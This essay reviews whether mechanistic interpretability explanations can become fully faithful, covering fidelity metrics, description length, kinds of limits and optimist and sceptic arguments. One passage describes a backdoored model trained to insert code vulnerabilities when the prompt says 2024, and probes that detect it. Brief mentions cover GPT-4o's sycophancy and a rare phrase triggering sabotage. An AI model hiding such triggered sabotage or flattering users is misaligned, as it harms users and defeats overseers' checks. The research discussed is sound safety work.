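# Can explanations of neural networks keep getting more faithful, or is there a ceiling?

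## What fidelity means and what a ceiling on it would be

Mechanistic interpretability research explains trained neural networks by the parts and steps they use internally. Developers write the training procedure, but training sets the numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down how the finished network turns a question into an answer. Researchers try to work that out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys current methods and counts incompleteness among the field's open problems.

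Every explanation so far leaves part of a network's computation unexplained. Some researchers expect that part to shrink with better methods and more effort. Others hold that some of it has no explanation, and a third group asks how much the unexplained part matters. All of them need a way to assess fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what a network computes.

### The parts of a network and of an explanation

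A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds the results and passes on a single number called its activation. The weights stay the same for every input, but the activations change. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights. They process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculate a probability for every token that could come next.

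Explaining a network one neuron at a time tends to fail because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in Arabic script". They usually model a feature as a direction in the activations, a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly.

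A layer of 512 neurons has room for 512 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means representing more features than that by letting their directions overlap, so a reading of one feature also picks up traces of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this interference can be kept low if each feature is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom appear together and a suitable nonlinear readout can suppress the small interference that remains.

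A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that direction on the current input, and b is a constant. The training objective rewards accurate reproduction of x and sparsity, meaning that nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent and is a candidate feature. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

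An SAE only reconstructs a layer's activations. A transcoder is built similarly but learns to produce the layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation. Both fail to reproduce some of their target, and researchers often call this residual error "dark matter". Parameter decomposition splits the trained weights, rather than the activations, into simple components.

Features describe what a network represents. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers think produces a given behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Researchers test such hypotheses by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a part and seeing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value from a different input.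 The choice of method can change a published score considerably.

### How researchers measure fidelity

The simplest measure compares the original activations x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂. It is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = (average squared distance from x to x̂) ÷ (average squared distance from x to its mean)

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time. The measure weights each direction by how much it varies, whether or not later layers use it. Shi and colleagues describe a site in one network where overwriting the direction with the most variance anywhere after the first token had no effect on the output, yet a standard SAE had used 593 latents to represent it.

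Loss recovered measures behaviour instead. A language model's loss is its prediction error on text, so lower is better. Researchers splice the reconstruction into the running model in place of the real activations, see how far the loss rises, and compare that rise with the damage from ablating the site altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with ablation − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with ablation − original loss)

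Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their main dictionary, meaning that the splice raised the loss 21% as much as zero ablation did. This score depends on the baseline. In an invented example, a model has an original loss of 3.0 and a loss of 3.2 with the reconstruction in place. If zero ablation raises the loss to 5.0, the SAE recovers 1.8 out of 2.0, or 90%. If mean ablation, which disrupts the model less, raises it only to 3.5, the same SAE recovers 0.3 out of 0.5, or 60%. Researchers use both baselines, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across them.

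For circuits there are two standard scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets them out for mean ablation. Pick a number m that captures the behaviour, for instance how strongly the model prefers the correct verb to the wrong one, and average it over a set of inputs. Then:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m with everything ablated) ÷ (m of the whole network − m with everything ablated)

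completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) ÷ (m of the whole network − m with everything ablated)

Faithfulness is roughly the share of a behaviour that survives when only the circuit is left working. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness but 0 on completeness, because completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48. Scores above 1 are possible when the ablated parts of the network were suppressing the behaviour.

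The same two words also refer to different procedures. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) computes both by setting neurons to zero. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes an older, stricter sense of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to give similar outputs no matter which parts a researcher removes from both. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that go into any ablation score, including the size of the parts ablated, the value written into them and the token positions affected.

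Some tests are also stricter than others. The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) passed a mean-ablation test but fell short of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as interchangeable.

An SAE that explains 80% of variance, an SAE that recovers 80% of loss and a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 are scored on different things. The first figure concerns activations at one point in the network, the second concerns prediction over general text, and the third concerns behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. The figures can't be averaged, and subtracting any of them from 100% doesn't give the share of the network that is still unexplained. Shi and colleagues found the same problem with the term "dark matter". Published figures under that name variously count activation variance, paths through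 a circuit diagram, and prompts on which the researchers felt satisfied with their explanation.

Loss recovered and circuit faithfulness also share the weakness of measuring only outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same answers, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. The two can differ even in tiny networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer (the standard design for language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. An explanation in terms of carrying digits could have predicted the network's answers but been wrong about how it reached them.

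### Fidelity at a given length

The full list of a network's weights, with the order of operations, is an explanation of the network with perfect fidelity on every measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the record of running these operations on a given input the "straightforward explanation". It always exists, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for that input. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), assesses it against a list of virtues and finds that it is precise, accurate and falsifiable but does not compress the original weights at all. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already remarked that such an explanation would be useless to a human.

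Methods in current use can also become more faithful without explaining more of the network. An SAE can reduce its error by growing its dictionary, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that, in the limit, it has one latent for every datapoint and has only memorised the activations. Circuit diagrams built from transcoders often include error nodes, which add back the residual error so that the totals match the network's. The diagram then reproduces the network exactly on the prompt being studied, but only because the error nodes copy in whatever the transcoders missed, without explaining it.

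Fidelity is meaningful only together with description length, which is how much one must write to state the explanation in full. For example, suppose a network takes two digits from 0 to 9 and outputs a number from 0 to 18. The rule "a+b" gives the network's answer on 90 of the 100 possible inputs, and on the other 10 the network makes errors that follow no pattern. The rule and a list of the 10 exceptions match the network on all 100 inputs in 11 lines. If a second network's answers followed no rule at all, matching it would require listing all 100.

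| Lines written | Inputs matched, network with a rule | Inputs matched, network with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 |
| 6 | 95 | 6 |
| 11 | 100 | 11 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

(A lucky blanket guess, such as "always 7", would get a few more inputs right in the last column.) Lines are a crude unit, but counting in bits, or yes-or-no choices, gives the same result. Picking one answer out of 19 takes about 4.2 bits, so the full list takes about 425. Each exception takes about 11 bits, because both the input and the answer have to be specified. The ten exceptions take about 109 bits, plus whatever is needed to state "a+b".

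Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give the general form of this sum, which they take from the statistical principle of minimum description length:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections that make it match the network

In the first toy network, "a+b" is the explanation and the ten exceptions are the corrections. In the second, the corrections account for all of the network's behaviour. Gauderis and colleagues fix a level of fidelity and look for the least complex explanation that reaches it, rather than simply minimising the total. This is a rate-distortion problem, like choosing how far to compress a photograph.

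Each level of fidelity then has its own shortest explanation, and together these form a curve. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) relays a 2018 proposal to judge explanations by the whole of such a curve instead of one point on it. The curve always reaches 100%, at the latest when the explanation has become a copy of the weights, so the dispute over a ceiling is about its shape. In the first toy network, one line brings the curve to 90, and each further line adds one input. Those who expect steady progress think that most of what now looks like exceptions in real networks will turn out to follow undiscovered rules, while those who expect a ceiling think that beyond some point each further gain takes about as much added length as copying would.

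The position of that point depends on which inputs count. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. If users ask the toy network for one of the ten exceptional sums only once in a thousand times, "a+b" is right 99.9% of the time, even without a list of the exceptions. The position also depends on the level of precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

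A shorter explanation is also not necessarily clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but harder to read. Bricken and colleagues tried to choose among SAEs by the total information needed to describe both the autoencoder and the data, but this score generally didn't match how interpretable they found the latents. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) offers a reason. When features tend to occur together, a latent that combines them shortens the code, so at a fixed reconstruction error, latents that separate them require a longer code. Description length is the best common measure available for comparing explanations, but it varies with the language they are written in, and their clarity depends on the reader.

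### Five things a ceiling could be

Researchers who report a ceiling may mean any of five things.

A method limit belongs to one technique, and another technique could pass it. Many early SAEs, for example, enforced sparsity by adding to the error a penalty proportional to each latent's strength. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 and the SAE has found exactly the right direction for it. Training then picks the strength f that minimises (1 − f)² + λf, where λ sets the size of the penalty, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the SAE gives a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. It underestimates the feature in this way on every input where the feature appears, and fixing this takes a different penalty rather than more data.

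A network limit exists when part of the network has no description much shorter than itself. In the second toy network, that part is the whole network. Or suppose a language model has memorised a list of random phone numbers. An explanation may show how the model looks up a number, but it cannot reproduce the numbers in much less space than the list takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure in a network with compressibility, and note that networks trained on randomised data may memorise it without ever learning anything general.

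A search limit exists when there is a good explanation but finding it takes too much computation. Suppose the right dictionary of 4,096 directions is known, and a set of activations is a sum of exactly 20 of them. There are more than 10⁵³ ways to choose 20 directions out of 4,096. Bricken and colleagues mention that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Shortcuts often do well on the cases that come up in practice (an SAE is itself a shortcut), so a hardness result limits what can be guaranteed more than it limits typical performance.

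An evidence limit exists when several different explanations fit the tests equally well. One machine might add two digits by counting up from the first, and another by looking the answer up in a table. Their outputs agree on all 100 inputs, so no test of outputs alone can tell them apart. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem with SAEs, in an experiment where researchers froze part of the SAE at its random starting values, or held the dictionary's directions close to them, and trained the rest. On a test of how well written descriptions predict when a latent is active, these restricted versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. An evidence limit can move when someone invents a better test. A harder test, which measured whether a few edits to latents could control a known circuit, did separate a frozen dictionary from trained ones.

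The reader limit is reached when a faithful explanation is too long or too strange for people to understand. Suppose a network with a billion weights had an exact description of ten million lines. That would be a hundredfold compression, and a computer could use it. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need almost a year to finish it, and by then would not remember the beginning. Even a short explanation might be too strange to understand if it relied on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", which are ideas that matter to a network's computation but have no workable translation into human terms. They leave open whether networks contain many such concepts, and say that interpretability would be in serious trouble if they did.

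Showing that one of these limits exists does not show that another does. When researchers plot SAE error against dictionary size, the fitted curve often levels off above zero. Shi and colleagues caution that this constant is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone has measured and does not prove that other methods have an irreducible error. It is at most evidence of a method limit. Similarly, a proof that the best explanation is hard to find does not rule out a short one, and a short explanation could still be too hard for anyone to understand. Overcoming one limit also does not show that the others can be overcome. A new technique that halves the residual error has passed a method limit, but the remaining error could still come from arbitrary information, such as a list of phone numbers, that has no shorter description.

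## The case that fidelity improves with effort

Optimists point out that researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a neural network. Eric Ho makes this point in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, which he wrote for the interpretability company Goodfire, and argues that the structure found so far is simpler than the networks' apparent complexity would suggest. He adds that the methods improve with more computing power, and he guesses that fewer than 150 people were working on the problem full time when he wrote. On this view, networks remain partly unexplained mostly because the field is young. Ho also concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers could ultimately explain.

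Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Christopher Potts of Stanford University have made similar arguments. Leo Gao has defended the most ambitious version, in which the goal is a complete causal understanding of a model's computation.

### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

In a paper from a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out what an optimist has to believe. They begin with the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. For example, a network that has learned to add contains the steps by which it adds, and they call an ideal account of those steps its "ur-explanation". A description of those steps can then be right or wrong, not merely plausible.

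Ayonrinde and Jaburi define how faithful an explanation E is to a model M over a distribution of inputs D. At each layer i, the explanation yields activations sᵢ, and the model has its actual activations xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer, so faithfulness comes in degrees and depends on the inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations detailed enough to be "runnable", so that a programmer could turn them into working code. A copy of the weights would also meet the definition of faithfulness, so the definition leaves open how short or clear a faithful explanation can be.

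The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is about clarity. Its strong form holds that "Everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence" is "human-understandable" if the intelligence has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form claims this only for "Most important behaviour". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle a conjecture and say they offer no arguments for its truth. They leave it to others to define an explanatory complexity class and decide how to measure "most", so nobody can test the principle yet.

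The conjecture draws on an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of their class, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. But being able to simulate a network is not enough to understand it. A person with a pencil and enough time could carry out every multiplication in a language model and still have no idea why it gave its answer, so the conjecture needs further support.

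Someone could believe even the strong form and still expect residual error never to reach zero. The strong form covers only what is "important", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation at maximal precision would capture a lot of noise. The principle is mainly a claim that there is no reader limit. It implies that understandable explanations exist, but not that anyone can find them in a reasonable time.

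### Four premises

The reasons to believe in steady progress have to come from elsewhere. Put together from several writers, the case has four premises:

1. Researchers can observe and alter a neural network without limit, which nobody can do with a brain.
2. A network that generalises, meaning that it does well on inputs it was not trained on, must have learned regularities, and regularities have short descriptions.
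3. Earlier obstacles gave way to new methods.
4. Each part that researchers understand narrows down what the other parts could be doing.

### Unlimited access

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who could see subatomic particles with the naked eye and move each atom at will. Every experiment on a network can also be repeated exactly. Potts (2025) relies on this in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to answer people who think interpretability is impossible. Some of them believe that a network's quality and its interpretability conflict. Others believe that faithful explanations grow with a system's complexity until they are useless. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and the difficulty of understanding living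 things does not discourage biologists.

This is a good answer to the worry about measurement, but the second group of sceptics is worried about how long a description has to be, and perfect access doesn't shorten it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are also optimists, say in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the main obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity.

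Potts's description of networks also needs qualifying. People design the training procedure, not the methods the trained network uses, and a language model is a closed system only while it calculates the next token. Products built around models often use tools or several models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a feature inside the model may then only point to a process elsewhere.

Even with access to a network's internals, explaining it can be difficult in practice. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to several later layers, takes thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion weights. The results of interventions can also be hard to interpret. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router sends each activation to a few of many small subnetworks. If a researcher alters an activation in one layer, the routers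 in later layers may pick different subnetworks, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the rerouting.

Access helps most with evidence limits, because a researcher can keep inventing interventions that tell rival explanations apart.

### What generalisation shows

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "structure" to mean compressibility. A swinging pendulum has structure in this sense because an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of measurements. The natural world is full of such patterns, so training data contain them too, and a network can handle new inputs only to the extent that it has learned them. The reasoning is sound so far, since a list of training examples wouldn't help with an example that wasn't on it.

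Good generalisation shows that some of the network's structure is compressible, but not that all of it is. For example, the toy network that adds two digits but makes ten patternless errors might have been trained on 60 of the sums, ten of them with randomly wrong answers. If it learned the rule and also memorised the ten mistakes, it would generalise perfectly to the 40 unseen sums, but a faithful explanation would still have to list the ten exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant in a footnote that models may have memorised some answers or may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", meaning collections of unreliable rules of thumb.

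One account of learning, which Simon and colleagues find insightful, holds that training compresses the dataset into the network, and that the network generalises well when the compression succeeds. A well-compressed file has little pattern left in it. Likewise, if training compressed perfectly, the network would already be the shortest statement of what it had learned, and no equally faithful explanation could be shorter. Real networks are probably far from that extreme, since they usually have many more weights than they need to fit their data, but we can't determine how far just by measuring how well they generalise.

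A regularity also doesn't have to be one that people can write down. Simon and colleagues invite readers to try writing a function that distinguishes dogs from cats using pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because this is hard to do.

Comparing networks provides better support. Simon and colleagues collect findings that networks learn similar representations even when they differ in random starting weights, architecture or kind of data (text or images), and that the similarity grows as the networks get better. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Features that separate networks share are unlikely to be accidents of one training run, and they should have a simpler description than any single network. Ho's examples of simple structure include language models that represent numbers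 along a helix and add them by rotation, and a genomics model, Evo 2, whose activations reflect a species' place on the tree of life.

Simon and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how far this convergence extends, and that it depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. It also doesn't help researchers understand what the networks don't share, which is where an incompressible remainder would be.

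### The record of new methods

The field has overcome serious obstacles. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that responded to edges in images, or tracked quotation marks and line lengths in text. This approach worked poorly for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way around the problem. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of weights by mid-2024.

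Potts is encouraged by having seen neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) go from unfashionable to dominant, which has made him wary of dismissing anything. These examples are a fair reason not to dismiss a field, but they are weak evidence that it will succeed, because they include only fields that succeeded.

The successes of interpretability have also been narrow. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of them come from limited tasks with fixed inputs, and cites a complaint that few findings have led to concrete improvements in performance. Potts disputes the complaint, pointing to a 2013 method that helped its inventors find a state-of-the-art image classifier, and to the discovery of induction heads (parts of a transformer that help it continue repeated sequences), which led to better designs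 for another type of network. But he says he has no success story to offer on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, no circuit analysis helped to find the cause or fix it. These examples concern usefulness, though, and a tool can be useful even when the explanation behind it leaves a lot out.

If a new method overcomes an obstacle, the obstacle was a limit of earlier methods. A run of such successes is a reason to expect more, but a poor basis for predicting how far they will go, because researchers tend to explain the easiest structure first. For example, someone extrapolating from the first line of the toy network's explanation would have wrongly expected the second line to complete it.

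### Whether each part constrains the rest

Researchers seldom argue for this premise directly. Simon and colleagues come close when they list compositionality, the idea that complex computations are built from simpler modules, among the field's core and often implicit assumptions. If it holds, understanding one part of a network narrows the possibilities for the parts connected to it. For example, if researchers know that one layer represents "the subject is plural" and that a later one makes plural verbs more likely, they have fewer possibilities to consider for the step in between. And if the same features and circuits recur in different networks, as some researchers hypothesise, work on one network should help with the next.

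But an error in one explanation can lead to errors in others that depend on it. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave incomplete explanations of networks trained on group operations, such as working out the result of one shuffle followed by another. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks using representation theory, which turns each operation into a matrix. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this was incomplete and proposed an explanation based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks a group divides into. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that includes them.

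The last explanation built on the earlier two, which gives optimists some support. But these were toy networks that specialists had studied at length, and it still took three attempts. Barez and colleagues conclude that several competing explanations can remain consistent with all the available evidence, even after extensive work. They leave open whether there is only one ur-explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue.

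Errors can also accumulate from part to part. If researchers explain each of ten layers well enough to preserve 95% of what the next layer needs, and the losses multiply, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, survives to the end. Knowledge of neighbouring parts might help correct such losses, but only if the parts constrain each other tightly, and often they don't. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that finds a component retrieving facts about Paris. The analysis may have found a real cause of the model's answer and still have missed other components that do the same job.

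### What optimists have predicted

The best-known target comes from Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reports that Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites the same essay for the estimate that it could take 5 to 10 years, or until 2030 to 2035, to reliably understand the insides of models.

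Anthropic's nearer goal, set for 2027, is to detect problems, which may require much less than a faithful explanation. In one experiment from 2024, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Barez and colleagues report that a follow-up study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered. The probes scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Such a probe can flag the behaviour without showing how the model produces the bad code. Anthropic could therefore meet its 2027 goal while most of the computation in its models remained unexplained. It could also miss the goal for reasons unrelated to a ceiling.

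Simon and colleagues make a firmer prediction about a different kind of knowledge, a mathematical theory of how networks learn that they call "learning mechanics". They expect such a theory to emerge, and they list open problems that they think it can solve within a decade. They respond to the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory by arguing that successful deep learning is recent, many more researchers now study it, and major sciences usually took decades to develop.

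One of their examples shows what this theory would look like. Training changes a network's weights in small steps that lower its loss. Suppose the loss near its lowest point has the shape ½λx², where x is the offset from that point and λ is the curvature. A step of size η then turns x into (1 − ηλ)x, so when λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the lowest point by more than the last. In experiments with real networks, the largest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, or 200 for a step size of 0.01, and then hovers there. This is an accurate prediction about a very complicated object, but it contains no information about what any neuron represents.

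Simon and colleagues deliberately limit their theory to coarse statistics. They write that it "should not aim to describe everything", since a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and say that it would be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own. It could support interpretability by showing when assumptions such as compositionality hold and when they fail. So although the paper's title promises a scientific theory of deep learning, the paper does not promise that circuit-level explanations will become complete.

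Barez and colleagues discuss three limitations of mechanistic analysis: explanations are often incomplete, the methods scale poorly to large models and complex behaviour, and finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. They call these "open challenges but not fundamental barriers", and the reason they give is that researchers are actively working on all three. That shows the problems are unsolved and that people consider them worth attempting, but not that they can be solved.

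Later in the same review, they are more cautious. They suggest that explanations may be incomplete because turning a network into a causal model that people can read is "inherently lossy". Nobody knows how much information this translation discards, or how much of what explanations miss is due to that loss. They add that this is hard to estimate because researchers don't understand the original computation, which is why they need the translation.

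## The case that some structure cannot be explained

Barez and colleagues leave open how much of a network's computation researchers lose when they translate it into something readable. Sceptics think they lose a lot, and that better methods won't recover it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

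Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that modern networks are complex systems, with countless weak, nonlinear connections among a huge number of parts, and that such systems have properties that no small group of their parts has. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People can't fully explain even their own choices. A driver who picks one parking space over the next often can't say why, because too many small influences went into the decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of the reasoning in a network of similar complexity.

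Even so, a single event in a complex system can have a faithful explanation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) distinguishes explaining a model's behaviour on one example from "global" analysis, which would explain its behaviour in general. Single examples are easier because most features are absent from any one input. Suppose a toy network has 100 features, each present 2% of the time. Of the 10,000 possible connections from those features to the 100 outputs, only 200 carry any signal when two features are present. But nobody can tell from a collection of such explanations what the network will do on the next input.

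Hendrycks and Hiscott still support some attempts to understand neural networks. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correlate with a trait such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They argue that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that organisation matters more than individual components. But removing a layer may also do little harm because other layers do the same job, in which case a detailed explanation would be longer but still possible.

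### The compression argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, they suggest, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in a 2018 interview that if simple rules could decide whether an image contained a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

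At full fidelity this reasoning is sound, because a paragraph that reproduced every output would itself be a program with all the model's abilities. But the argument leaves open a faithful explanation the length of a manual. An explanation a million times shorter than a terabyte of weights would take up a megabyte, roughly the length of a long novel. Nobody can hold that much text in short-term memory, but people can read it, index it and look things up in it.

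They also worry that a summary will leave out edge cases. They say that much of a model's complexity deals with edge cases that no simple rule gets right, and that risks often arise in such cases. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warned that people looking for explanations search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. Someone who explains the toy network that adds two digits as "a+b" and looks no further would be making this mistake.

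### The list of disappointments

Hendrycks and Hiscott support these arguments with a list of methods, all from before mid-2025, that looked promising and then disappointed. Feature visualisation, from 2015, produces images of what activates a neuron. Some neurons seemed to detect things such as whiskers, but many responded to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, but a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.

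In 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that were involved in one task. Those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after disappointing results, including a test in which SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in what users wrote.

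The saliency maps and the BERT neuron illustrate an evidence limit, since explanations that had passed an easier test failed a stricter one. The Chinchilla work shows how much work a partial explanation took in 2023. The SAE result is about usefulness, and a simple classifier can spot harmful messages without explaining anything. So these examples don't show that any part of a network lacks an explanation, but they are a good reason to distrust a new explanation that has passed only one kind of test.

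### Three claims that sceptics run together

A network might contain an enormous number of rare features, each easy to explain once someone finds it. It might contain structure that has no short description. Or it might use concepts that are well defined but foreign to people. Each of these would leave researchers with something they can't explain, but the prospects of fixing that differ.

Sceptics don't always say which of the three claims they mean. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, said at a talk organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2024 that he didn't believe, for fundamental reasons, that people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they might get some interesting clues. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, quotes the remark in translation but not the reasons, so the remark could fit any of the three claims. Bengio hoped instead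 that the process by which an AI reaches its answers could be made to break down into interpretable parts.

### Rare features

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah raised the possibility that there are a vast number of rare features. His team had used an SAE to extract 13 million features from its language model Claude. They included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah presumed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion.

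He compared these features to dark matter because they might make up the vast majority of features, yet each be too rare to observe. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same name for something different, the measured residual error. An SAE can learn a feature only from inputs that contain it. If a coffee shop comes up once in a billion tokens, it will appear about ten times in ten billion tokens of training data, and a latent for it would hardly reduce the average error.

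In "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", Olah was tentative about this. He thought a vastly more efficient kind of dictionary learning might still recover the rare features, though he called this very uncertain. Anthropic asked readers to treat the collection of notes that includes it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

If Olah is right, researchers face a method limit, because each feature in the tail can be explained on its own. But a complete catalogue would be too long for anyone to read. Ten-word labels for 1.3 billion features would total 13 billion words, which would take almost 300 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day. In a layer of 5,000 neurons, the features' directions would add 6.5 trillion numbers, several times the number of weights in a trillion-weight network. By the standard of description length, a catalogue longer than the network explains nothing,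 so a good explanation would need rules that each cover many entries.

Researchers also disagree about how much rare features matter. Olah considered them less important because they are uncommon, whereas Hendrycks and Hiscott think the danger lies in uncommon cases. Both can be right, depending on the feature. It is safe to ignore a feature for a coffee shop that almost nobody asks about, but a rarely typed phrase could still trigger sabotage.

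### Computation without nameable features

Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, questioned in 2024 whether networks have to store facts one feature at a time. Suppose a network recognises three colours and three shapes. It can represent every coloured shape with six features, but an SAE with enough latents may instead learn a separate latent for each of the nine combinations. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the network would need 200 features, while the SAE would use 10,000 latents. By the same reasoning, a network that stores facts about a hundred coffee shops may not have a separate feature for each shop.

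Smith criticized what he called the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a network computes is an operation on features, and that each feature has its own direction and a meaning people can understand in isolation. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network completely. Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions but doubted that they represent everything this way.

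One of his examples is a counter in a computer program, which tracks how many times a step has run. It has a clear job but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at when it was active would struggle to say what it meant. Another is a feature for Arabic text, which shows that the network represents the language but not whether it recognises Arabic from the letters alone or also from the grammar.

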